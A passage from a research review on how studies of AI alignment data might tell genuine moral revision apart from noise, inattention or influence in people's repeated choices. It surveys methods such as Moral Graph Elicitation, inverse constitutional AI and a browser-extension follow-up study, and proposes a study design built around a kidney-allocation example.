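The arrows come from participants' judgments of moral changes that they did not have to make themselves. Participants read about an invented person's change in a story that GPT-4 had written to make it look like growth. A vote therefore shows that people find a change admirable when they read a favourable account of it, but not whether they had ever made that change or would keep to it.

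Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the votes. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half the participants the reverse story, in which a person devoted to curiosity comes to value discipline. If many participants found that person wiser too, the arrow between the two values would reflect how the story was written more than the values themselves.

The researchers also wanted the stories to describe transitions in which the new value clarifies the old one or balances it with something else. They excluded "shifts in focus", in which a person decides that something different matters. If the woman came to think that counting convictions punishes people twice, one could describe this as a gain in wisdom, since both views are about justice. If she stopped caring about dependents and began to care about life-years, that would be a shift in focus. Either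 change could be a moral revision if she had a reason for it and stood by it.

One participant did describe a change in her own views. Asked about abortion, she first called it murder. When the chatbot asked about her past, she said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college. She was already a Christian but would have had an abortion, because she was "more concerned about myself". She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

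Few records of moral change are as informative as her account, which includes the earlier view, the later view, the circumstances and a reason, although she recalled all of this years later. Her values card, "Religious Adherence", includes none of it. The card lists situations, feelings, actions and consequences connected with following one's faith, and it would have looked the same if she had always held the later view. She also insisted that the value should apply only to Christians, but the chatbot closed the interview without adding that limit to the card.

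The transcripts therefore contained the material for studying real changes. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that stories from participants' conversations might one day replace the generated ones. An arrow would then represent a transition that at least one person reports having made.

### The case for recording why people value things

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for this kind of data. They want AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments, to serve what people value. They think information about values is lost as it passes up through these institutions. For example, a platform records a user's wish for connection as engagement, and investors then see it as quarterly revenue.

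Edelman and colleagues blame part of this loss on preference models. A ranking omits the reason behind it, so a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or yielding to social pressure. Likewise, if researchers had only a society's preferences before and after it rejected slavery, the rejection would look like any other change of taste. Edelman and colleagues want models that can distinguish a reconsideration people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

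They also consider written principles inadequate. "Be helpful" does not settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and written principles can include slogans as easily as values. They propose "thick models of value", which place conditions on what counts as a value and on how values relate to each other. One possible condition is that a new value must improve on an old one in the person's own judgment, for example by correcting an omission in the old value. They give Moral Graph Elicitation as a working example.

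They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, needs several disciplines to work together, and has few implementations. There are also objections to the argument itself.

Preferences can have more structure than Edelman and colleagues allow. In Flanigan and Si's model, for instance, researchers could identify a change in a single priority. The problem with ordinary preference data comes from collecting a single answer and fitting a single score, which researchers could change while still using preferences.

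The conditions on what counts as a value can also change what people said, although Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which leaves speakers free to say what they like. The participant who called abortion murder was making a claim about what God commands, and she thought it wrong to encourage anyone in another religion. The chatbot turned her claim about what is true for everyone into a personal setting when it told her that her card would guide only its conversations with her.

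Recording people's reasons does not rule out manipulation, because someone manipulated by a skilled persuader may sincerely report that her new value corrects an oversight in her old one.

### Reasons that people give

The most direct way to collect reasons is to have people themselves state what mattered to them when they answer. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions that they considered realistic and important in their culture, on subjects such as family duties. They then recorded their answers and which values should take priority. The dataset covers more than 6,000 such questions.

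People in the study gave similar answers on the basis of different values, so someone's priorities can change without changing their answer. General questionnaires about values only weakly predicted which values people put first in a concrete situation, and those priorities could even reverse between topics. If the woman ranked fairness first in a question about her family and last in one about kidneys, she might hold both views at once rather than have changed her mind. Researchers would need to measure her priorities for the same situation twice to observe a change.

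### Reasons that a model proposes and people edit

Writing reasons takes effort, so some researchers have a language model propose them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas start from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten dimensions such as moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. It also judges which options score higher on each dimension. Ten weights, one for each named dimension, then represent a person's preferences.

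The researchers tested this on 450 people, who each made 20 choices about which action was "more ethical or understandable". One group only made choices. The other two groups also saw three statements after each choice about what it suggested they cared about. One of these groups kept or removed each statement, and the other could adjust the position the model had given it on a five-step scale.

Their edits produce a provisional weight, θ̄, for each dimension. If the model suggests four times, at a strength of 1, that the woman cares about accountability, and she keeps the statement three times, θ̄ is 0.75 before rescaling. The computer then looks for the weights θ that minimize

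penalty for the recorded choices + (λ/2) × Σθ² + (μ/2) × Σ(θ − θ̄)²

The choices contribute the same penalty as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The λ term penalizes extreme weights, and the μ term pulls each weight towards the value her edits suggest. A larger μ gives her edits more influence relative to her choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy on choices they had held back, and ran the same experiment with 449 people choosing films. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

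| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding edits that keep or remove a statement | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding edits on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The edits improved accuracy most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. People also preferred the summary of their values that drew on their edits in every version of the experiment, including the film version in which keeping and removing statements did not improve accuracy. So people can evidently recognise themselves in a description even when it predicts their choices no better.

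A model generated the statements, and participants could only accept, reject or adjust them. Someone who had chosen for a reason outside the ten dimensions had no way to record it. A statement may also suggest a reason that the person had not considered, and people can fluently defend even an answer that has been reversed. The gain in accuracy on moral dilemmas is good evidence that the edits contain real information, but it cannot show that each accepted statement describes the person's actual reason for the choice.

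The experiment took one session and did not look for changes of mind, which the averaging would hide. θ̄ would be 0.5 if the woman kept the statement about accountability on her first two opportunities and removed it on the last two because she had changed her mind, but also if she alternated between keeping and removing it. The individual edits have an order, so researchers could look for a lasting switch before averaging.

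### Reasons that a model supplies alone

Inverse constitutional AI requires no further input from the person who made the choices. It reverses constitutional AI by deriving principles from judgments. As *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes it, a language model takes pairs from an existing dataset and proposes principles that would justify the recorded choices. A model then applies these principles to the pairs to check whether they reproduce the original choices.

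The result is easier to read than a reward model, and a developer might notice a principle that nobody intended to teach. But it is a hypothesis about the data. The woman's choice of A fits "favour patients without a criminal record", "favour those who have waited longest" and "favour those who will work more hours". More choices would rule out some of these principles, but could not distinguish between two that always lead to the same choice. Running the method separately on Monday's and Thursday's data would give two sets of principles, and the difference between them would still be a model-generated hypothesis about why she changed.

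Kingslin and colleagues have tried to improve the principles through a structured debate between personas. The debate could produce more possible reasons, but they would come from the personas rather than the woman. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* argues that the existing methods also leave much of the decision procedure unspecified.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026), a separate work from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had participants compare a set of principles grounded in reasons and values that people had given with a set that inverse constitutional AI had inferred from preferences. On moral grounding, 43 participants preferred the set based on human reasons, 2 preferred the other and 6 saw no difference. When asked which set they would personally want an AI system to follow, 41 chose the one based on human reasons and 10 chose the other.

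Participants compared two documents and most often mentioned factual accuracy when explaining which they preferred. One liked that the principles based on human reasons addressed misinformation. People may favour a set of principles because it covers a subject they worry about, so its popularity is weak evidence that it describes why anyone made the original choices.

### Asking again after people have acted

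The method that follows people over time comes from research on chatbots in daily use. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE opens a small window where they can rate the reply for accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and other qualities.

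The extension then checks for a related email. For example, if the person asked about holiday destinations and later opens a booking confirmation, a second window shows the original conversation. The person is asked whether the reply influenced what they did and whether they would now rate it differently. The window also requests permission to share their browsing history, but only for the time between the two ratings.

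Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations. Of these, 71 had both ratings, which were 44 hours apart on average. Most of the conversations were about homework.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change (five-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
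| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People became more critical on every quality, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. If the 29 falls in clarity ratings were independent, the p-value would be tiny. Four people whose average ratings all fell would give a p-value of 0.068, so the tests probably compared participants rather than single ratings. That is the right approach with eight people, but it leaves few data points. With five qualities to test, a p-value of 0.045 for trust could easily be due to chance.

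The explanations participants gave in interviews are more useful. They described revising their opinions after trying the advice, checking it elsewhere, or being reminded of the conversation. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and after confirming this, the participant trusted the chatbot's reply less. In this case researchers have both judgments and the event between them, and they can see that a new fact caused the change.

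Browsing records sometimes supported such accounts. One participant read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy and wrote that the extra time had helped. The record confirms that the reading came before the second rating, but not that it caused the change. The participant might have given higher ratings two days later anyway.

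The ratings were about the quality of chatbot replies, which is very different from moral preferences. A travel plan can turn out badly and give people a reason to reconsider, whereas the woman may never learn what happened to patients A and B. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight. Still, theirs is the only one of these methods that combines a dated judgment, a later judgment of the same thing and some evidence of what happened in between.

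### What each method records and what it costs

| Method | What researchers store | Who supplies the reason | Change or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of conflict or indifference | A choice, or that the person could not decide | Nobody | State |
| Priority-aware learning (proposed) | Stated priorities and the choices interpreted through them | The person | State |
| Compromise and reframed options | A choice among four options | A model labels the chosen option | State, under two formats |
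| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interview, values card and votes on stories | The person, in a model's wording; a model writes the stories | State, plus opinions about an invented person's change |
| Stated value priorities (Yao and colleagues) | An answer and the values behind it | The person | State |
| Weights to words | Choices and edits to suggested reasons | A model, subject to the person's edits | State |
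| Inverse constitutional AI | Existing choices and inferred principles | A model | State |
| BITE | Two dated ratings, comments and, with consent, browsing history | The person | Change |

The richer records take longer to collect. A comparison in the kidney study took about 22 seconds and cost 7 cents. Each moral dilemma in *From Weights to Words* took about 43 seconds, averaging the whole session over its 20 choices, and an interview for a moral graph took about 15 minutes. BITE's users received 40 to 100 dollars each, or roughly 5 to 11 dollars per pair of ratings.

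Methods that collect reasons also reveal more about the people who take part. Participants in the moral graph study talked about their faith, their families and their pregnancies, and the researchers needed only a simple prompt to identify everyone who had mentioned having or considering an abortion. BITE keeps browsing history on the user's own computer until they agree to share a particular part of it. Even so, three of its eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. For moral questions, the most useful evidence may be the most private, since a person might have changed her mind because of an illness or a conversation with her husband.

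Every added question can also influence the answer. The moral graph interviewer steered people away from rules and towards things to pay attention to, and the stories then recommended a direction of change. In *From Weights to Words*, the model marked a position on the scale before the participant had touched it. One BITE user said the repeated ratings had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and that they had become more critical of its praise. If the woman had to explain on Monday why she chose A, she might spend the next three days thinking about B's convictions, and the question would be one of the reasons she chose B on Thursday.

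## What a study would need to record to explain a moral revision

The woman's two answers are weak evidence that her ranking of the patients changed. They don't show why it changed, if it did, or what she would say next month. Researchers could collect most of the missing evidence with existing methods, but no published study appears to combine them.

### Studies that combine some of the parts

The 2025 kidney study recorded response times and answers to repeated pairs, but hardly any reasons. Keswani and colleagues conclude that explaining changed answers will require data about people's reasoning as well as their choices. Gebreegziabher and colleagues came closer to collecting such data with their browser extension BITE, but its users judged chatbot replies rather than moral questions.

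*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned what people saw before they could revise a moral verdict. Each participant first gave a verdict on two real-life dilemmas from a set of 135 and said how confident they were. Depending on their group, they then saw how controversial the dilemma was, how certain other people were, or both, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then gave a second verdict and confidence rating, and could add their reasons. Both verdicts came in the same survey, so participants could easily remember the first one. The experiment also can't show whether anyone who changed their verdict still agreed with the change a week later.

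A fuller study could combine the repeated pairs from the kidney study with the random assignment from experiments like this one. The rest of the procedure below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

1. In each session the woman makes 60 comparisons, in which six pairs appear twice. She can answer "undecided". Software records how long she takes and which lines she reads.
2. After a random selection of her answers, she says how strong her preference was and what mattered most to her.
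3. At the end of the session she answers some factual questions, then reports anything relevant that she has read, discussed or experienced since the last session.
4. In a later session, the researchers mix in new pairs on which her stated reason and her earlier weights predict different choices.
5. Only then do they show her two of her answers that conflict and ask which one she stands by. They ask again a month later.

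The order of these steps matters. If she saw Monday's answer before giving her reason on Thursday, she might explain why the two answers differ instead of why she made Thursday's choice. People can fluently defend even answers they never gave. And if she publicly committed to B before judging the new pairs, she might choose consistently just to avoid embarrassment.

### Repeated, reworded and reordered questions

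Ghafouri and colleagues list four checks on whether answers reflect preferences, and the data each one requires. The last column of the table applies them to kidneys.

| Check | What the dataset needs | What it can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same item in several sessions | Non-attitudes | The woman judges A and B on Monday and Thursday |
| Framing | Equivalent items in different words | Constructed preferences | "2 child dependents" becomes "cares for 2 children" |
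| Order | Randomised presentation | Satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort | The crimes line is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom |
| Shared meaning | Several items on one subject, and data about who answered | People who understand the question differently | Several pairs involve convictions |

Wording can greatly affect how harmful a person judges a prompt to be. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 281 cases in which one person had rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7 percent of them, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

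Rewording a moral question without changing its content is difficult, though. If "two past serious crimes" is replaced with "has served two prison sentences", the woman learns that B has already been punished, which could be why she changes her mind.

Repeating an identical question mainly shows how noisy her answers are. Suppose she chooses A both times on Monday and B both times on Thursday. That sequence has a probability of about 6 percent if she kept her original weights and 17 percent if she stopped counting convictions on Wednesday. It is evidence of a change, but it is only about three times as likely with the change as without it. The change would lower her chance of choosing A from 60 to 31 percent. To detect that drop by repetition alone, at the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 43 answers before the change and 43 after it.

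Repeating a question also can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. The kidney study defined past crimes as convictions. Someone who overlooked that definition and counted accusations might still answer with perfect consistency, so researchers would have to ask how she understood "past crimes".

Attention checks also can't show whether a participant read everything about the patients. In response to the objection that inattention explains inconsistent answers, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who pass such checks are inconsistent too. But in the kidney study's checks, one of the patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the organ, so a participant could pass them in every session without ever reading the line about crimes.

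### Strength of preference and response time

If the woman reports a slight preference for A on Monday and a slight preference for B on Thursday, choice noise is enough to explain the switch. Noise is a poor explanation if she reports a clear preference both times. She may still have missed a line in a patient's description, because people can feel sure of a choice even when they have only half read the descriptions.

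Such ratings are also noisy. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which people marked each preference between two chatbot replies as slight or clear. Using these marks improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

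Their main interest was in response times, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. ResponseRank sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If sⱼ is the score difference between the chosen and rejected options in comparison j, then

probability that j comes next in the ranking = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over everything not yet ranked)

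A dummy entry with a fixed score of 0 comes last in every ranking, which trains the model to give the chosen option the higher score. When there is only one comparison to rank, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The method ranks each person's response times separately, so a habitually slow reader doesn't look undecided.

In simulations, ResponseRank did as well as the Bradley-Terry model using 61 to 83 percent as much data. But the researchers had programmed the simulated people to decide faster when their preferences were stronger. The method performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these times were too long to be informative because people also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write justifications. A study of moral revision should therefore stop timing when the participant chooses,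 before asking her anything else.

Even an accurate response time has several possible explanations. A slow answer could mean that the woman found the choice close or distressing, that she was working through a new consideration, or that her phone rang. She may answer quickly because she has a strong preference, skipped a line, or remembers what she chose on Monday. In the kidney study, inconsistency could go with either slower or faster answers. Participants who took longer were less consistent overall, but those who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable session models.

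### Which lines she read

Xing suggests measuring response time or another sign of effort to help distinguish close calls from differences that people fail to notice, and adds that annotation platforms typically record response times already. Each person needs their own baseline here too, because in the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, the same difference in angle affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'.

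A record of what the woman looked at would be more specific. Researchers could use an eye tracker, or hide each value until she moves the cursor over it. If she spent two seconds on the crimes line on Monday and did not look at it on Thursday, that would be strong evidence that it played no direct part in Thursday's choice.

A skipped line is weak evidence of carelessness. It could be a result of moral revision, since someone who has concluded that convictions shouldn't count has no reason to keep reading about them. Long looks are ambiguous too. In the bar experiment, each additional second spent looking at one bar instead of the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, but Xing cannot say how much of this the looking caused. Hiding values also makes reading more laborious, which may cause some of the skipping that researchers want to measure.

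### Beliefs, reasons and events

To check whether a participant's factual beliefs have changed, researchers might ask her how likely a patient who has committed two serious crimes is to commit another. If her estimate fell from 40 percent on Monday to 10 percent on Thursday, she may care about public safety as much as before but see B as less of a threat. Researchers should ask at the end of every session, because asking just before she judges B would draw her attention to the crimes.

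When researchers ask the participant for her reason, a neutral question such as "What mattered most in this choice?" is better than "Why did you change your mind?", because the second question reveals that she changed it. They also need to record her reason on Monday. If she already said then that the courts had punished B enough, the same reason on Thursday does not explain the switch.

Events between sessions are harder to capture. BITE's users shared some of their browsing history and also filled in a short daily diary, because the extension missed chatbot conversations on their phones. A diary can also cover arguments at the dinner table, but it misses anything a person doesn't notice or isn't willing to report. A study could use Franklin and colleagues' account of what shapes preferences as a checklist. It includes people's own behaviour, their knowledge and abilities, and their physical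 and social surroundings. For the woman, that could mean asking whether she has visited someone in hospital, learned anything about prisons, or heard friends discuss crime.

### Choosing between her own answers

When researchers finally show her both answers, they should leave out the dates and put the two in random order, because she might favour the newer one just because it is newer. She should be able to say that she stands by A, by B, by either or by neither. "Either" suggests that she finds the two options almost equally good. If she stands by A and says she must have misread something, Thursday's answer was probably a slip. Keswani and colleagues make a related suggestion for people who deliberate at length over every case, which is to follow their current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies to them.

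A participant's verdict on her own moral revision is a preference about her preferences, and it depends on how she feels when she gives it. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people think their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection. Asking for the verdict at the end of a quiet online session favours the reflective answer, which is a reason to ask again later and in other circumstances.

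### Causes that researchers can assign

A diary entry about an article doesn't show that the article changed her mind. Researchers can't randomly give people an illness or a religious conversion, but they can randomise more than arguments:

- They can send half the participants an article about punishment and the other half one on an unrelated subject.
- They can show a repeated pair early in the session to some people and late to others, to measure the effect of tiredness.
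- They can move the crimes line between the top and the bottom of the list, to measure the effect of inattention.
- They can ask for reasons after some answers and not others, to measure the effect of asking.

These comparisons show how common each mechanism is across the group. For one person's switch, they give a starting estimate of how likely each mechanism is, which the rest of her record can raise or lower. The table shows what each mechanism would usually produce.

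| Mechanism of change | Repeated answers | Lines read | Beliefs about facts | New cases | When she sees both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral revision | Switch and stay switched | All, or all but those she now thinks irrelevant | Same | Fit her new reason | Stands by the new one, then and later |
| New fact | Switch and stay switched | All | Changed | Fit her new belief | Stands by the new one while she believes the fact |
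| Inattention | Vary with the layout | Misses a line that she thinks relevant | Same | Change when she can't miss the line | Stands by the one she gave after reading everything |
| Tiredness | Change late in a session | Fewer as the session goes on | Same | Fit her old weights when she is rested | Stands by the one she gave when rested |
| Choice noise | Go back and forth, even within a session | All | Same | Fit her old weights | Often accepts either |
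| Preference formed during the study | Vary at first, then settle | All at first, perhaps fewer later | Same | Fit her later answers better | Usually stands by the later one |
| Influence she would reject | Switch after the contact | All | Same or changed | May fit the reason she was given | Disowns the new one once she knows about the influence |

Several mechanisms can operate together, and no single column of the data identifies one. Manipulation and moral revision could look identical in every column until someone tells a participant how she was influenced.

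### A worked record

Suppose the woman judged her original pair twice in each session. Her Monday weights are those from the original example. All the entries here are invented.

| What researchers recorded | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A, A | B, B |
| Strength of preference | Slight, slight | Clear, clear |
| Response time (her average is 22 seconds) | 31 and 27 seconds | 18 and 16 seconds |
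| Time spent on the crimes line | 2.1 and 1.8 seconds | 0.4 and 0.3 seconds |
| Estimated chance that a patient like B offends again | 30% | 30% |
| What mattered most | "B's crimes, and A has waited longer" | "B's children. The courts have already punished the crimes, so they shouldn't count" |
| Since the last session | Not applicable | Read an article about sentencing |

Her estimate of the danger did not change, so she probably did not form a new belief about reoffending. Choice noise would not easily produce two clear preferences for B. But she barely looked at the crimes line on Thursday. She may have ignored it on principle, or she may have overlooked it and then given a respectable reason when asked.

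Three kinds of new case can help separate these possibilities. In each, two patients are alike except that one has committed four serious crimes and would gain twenty more years of life. By her original weights, the extra years add 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 to the log-odds that she picks that patient, and the crimes subtract 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. She therefore picks that patient 23 percent of the time if she counts the crimes (log-odds of −1.2) and 77 percent if she ignores them (+1.2).

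- In the *usual layout*, the four convictions are on one line among eight.
- In the *unmissable layout*, the number of convictions appears alone on a screen, and she has to type it in before she can continue.
- In the *untried case*, the layout is again unmissable, but the patient has admitted to four crimes for which no court ever tried them.

The next table shows how often she would pick the patient with the crimes if she weighed an untried crime as heavily as she used to weigh a conviction.

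| Explanation | Usual layout | Unmissable layout | Untried case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, for the reason she gave | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| Revision, because a hospital should not judge character | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Inattention, if she now habitually skips the crimes line | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Invented reason, while she still counts crimes as before | 23% | 23% | 23% |

If she picks the patient with the crimes in both layouts but not in the untried case, her choices support the view that she revised her preference for the reason she gave. If she picks that patient only in the usual layout, inattention is the likelier explanation. If she never picks that patient, her reason was probably invented, or at least has no influence on her choices. A single lapse of attention on Thursday would also produce this last pattern, because she would be reading the line about the crimes again by the time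 she saw the new cases. Only the reading record could then show that inattention caused the switch.

A study would need to ask a participant about each kind of case more than once. Her choices are noisy, so with one answer for each of the three kinds, her answers would exactly match her real view only 45 percent of the time. If the study asked about five pairs of each kind and used her majority answer for each, her answers would match about 77 percent of the time. The fifteen comparisons would take her about five and a half minutes.

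If she passes this test, stands by B when she sees both answers, and says the same a month later, she meets the definition of a moral revision. The researchers still could not be certain that the reason came before Thursday's choice.

### How many questions to ask, and after which answers

During a session, software can ask a follow-up question when a participant's answer to a repeated pair differs from her previous one. It can't detect departures from her usual answer, because researchers know which answer she gives most often only at the end. At the 6 to 20 percent found in the kidney study, she would depart from her usual answer in 0.7 to 2.4 of a session's 12 repeated presentations, and a question after each would be a light burden. For someone with fixed preferences, two answers to the same pair differ nearly twice as often, or 11 to 32 percent of the time, so she would get 1.4 to 3.8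 questions per session from the second session on.

Asking participants only about the answers they changed would give a misleading record. Suppose 30 of 100 people who switched mention that the courts had already punished B. If 30 of 100 people who did not switch would mention it too, these mentions don't help explain why the first group switched, but a study that asked only that group would miss this. Participants might also realize that being asked about an answer means they have contradicted themselves, and start trying to be consistent.

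Many people who revise their views don't change their answer. On the woman's pair, someone who stops counting convictions gives two different answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for someone whose weights stay the same. If 10 percent of participants had made this revision and researchers questioned only people whose answers changed, just 11 percent of those questioned would have made it. The researchers would also miss nearly half of the participants who had.

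They should therefore ask about unchanged answers too. If they ask about as many unchanged answers as changed ones, each session would have about 3 to 8 follow-up questions. At an assumed minute per question and the kidney study's rate of 12 dollars an hour, this would add 3 to 8 minutes to a 22-minute session and cost roughly 50 cents to 1.50 dollars. The factual questions and the diary would take a few minutes more. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items to keep costs down, but they say nobody yet knows how small it can be.

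Researchers could measure how much the questions themselves change people's minds by leaving a random group of participants unquestioned until the end. If that group changes its answers less often, the questions caused some of the changes in the questioned group. The unquestioned group can also judge the new cases. If the article leads them to disregard convictions in those cases as often as the questioned group does, people did not need the question to find the reason.

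### Days, months and missing participants

Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over periods longer than their study covered. In eight days, few people fall ill, become parents or lose their faith, and many will remember some of their earlier answers. A week is also too short to find out whether someone still holds a new view after forgetting the argument for it.

Long gaps between sessions cause other problems. More happens in between, so it becomes harder to tell what mattered, and more participants drop out. Even within two weeks, fewer than a third of the kidney study's participants provided three valid sessions. People who change their minds about the whole exercise may be among the first to leave.

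Researchers could instead hold three or four sessions within a week and repeat the set six months later. Differences within a week would show how much people's answers vary when little has happened to them. A larger difference between the two sets would be evidence of lasting change. The diary would still have to cover the six months, perhaps with a short entry every fortnight, because few people can remember months later what persuaded them.

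### Training a model on the record

A developer does not have to decide outright whether the woman revised her view. A learner, meaning the program that fits a model to her answers, can assign a probability to each explanation and update it with Bayes' rule:

new probability of an explanation ∝ starting probability × how well it predicts what she did

The four explanations from the worked record each start with a probability of 25 percent. Suppose she judges one new pair of each kind, and picks the patient with the crimes in both layouts but not in the untried case. If she revised for her stated reason, the probability of these three choices is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or about 45 percent. The next table gives the results for all four explanations.

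| Explanation | Probability of her three choices | New probability, starting at 25% each | New probability, starting at 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, for the reason she gave | 45% | 59% | 35% |
| Revision, because a hospital should not judge character | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Habitual inattention | 14% | 18% | 42% |
| Invented reason | 4% | 5% | 13% |

The model can then average over the explanations. If she revised her view for either reason, her considered chance of choosing A over B is 31 percent; otherwise it is still 60 percent. With equal starting probabilities, the average is 38 percent, which favours B. With the more sceptical starting probabilities in the last column, it is 47 percent, almost a tie, and the learner would do better to ask her about more new pairs than to commit to either patient.

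The starting probabilities must come from somewhere other than her choices. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that learning both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour requires normative assumptions. Randomised comparisons can help set these probabilities. In the earlier punishment article example, a learner could start from a 41 percent chance (17 of 41 switches) that the article caused a given reader's switch, provided it stopped nobody from switching.

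This approach also loses less information than deleting unreliable answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent people had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. The scale could explain some of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

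Discounting everything the woman said on Monday would be wasteful for a similar reason. If she revised her view of convictions, her earlier answers about them are out of date, but those answers are still good evidence of how she weighs children against years of life. A learner with the full record could re-estimate the weight she gives to convictions and keep its other estimates. If she was only tired on Thursday, the learner should rely on all of Monday's answers.
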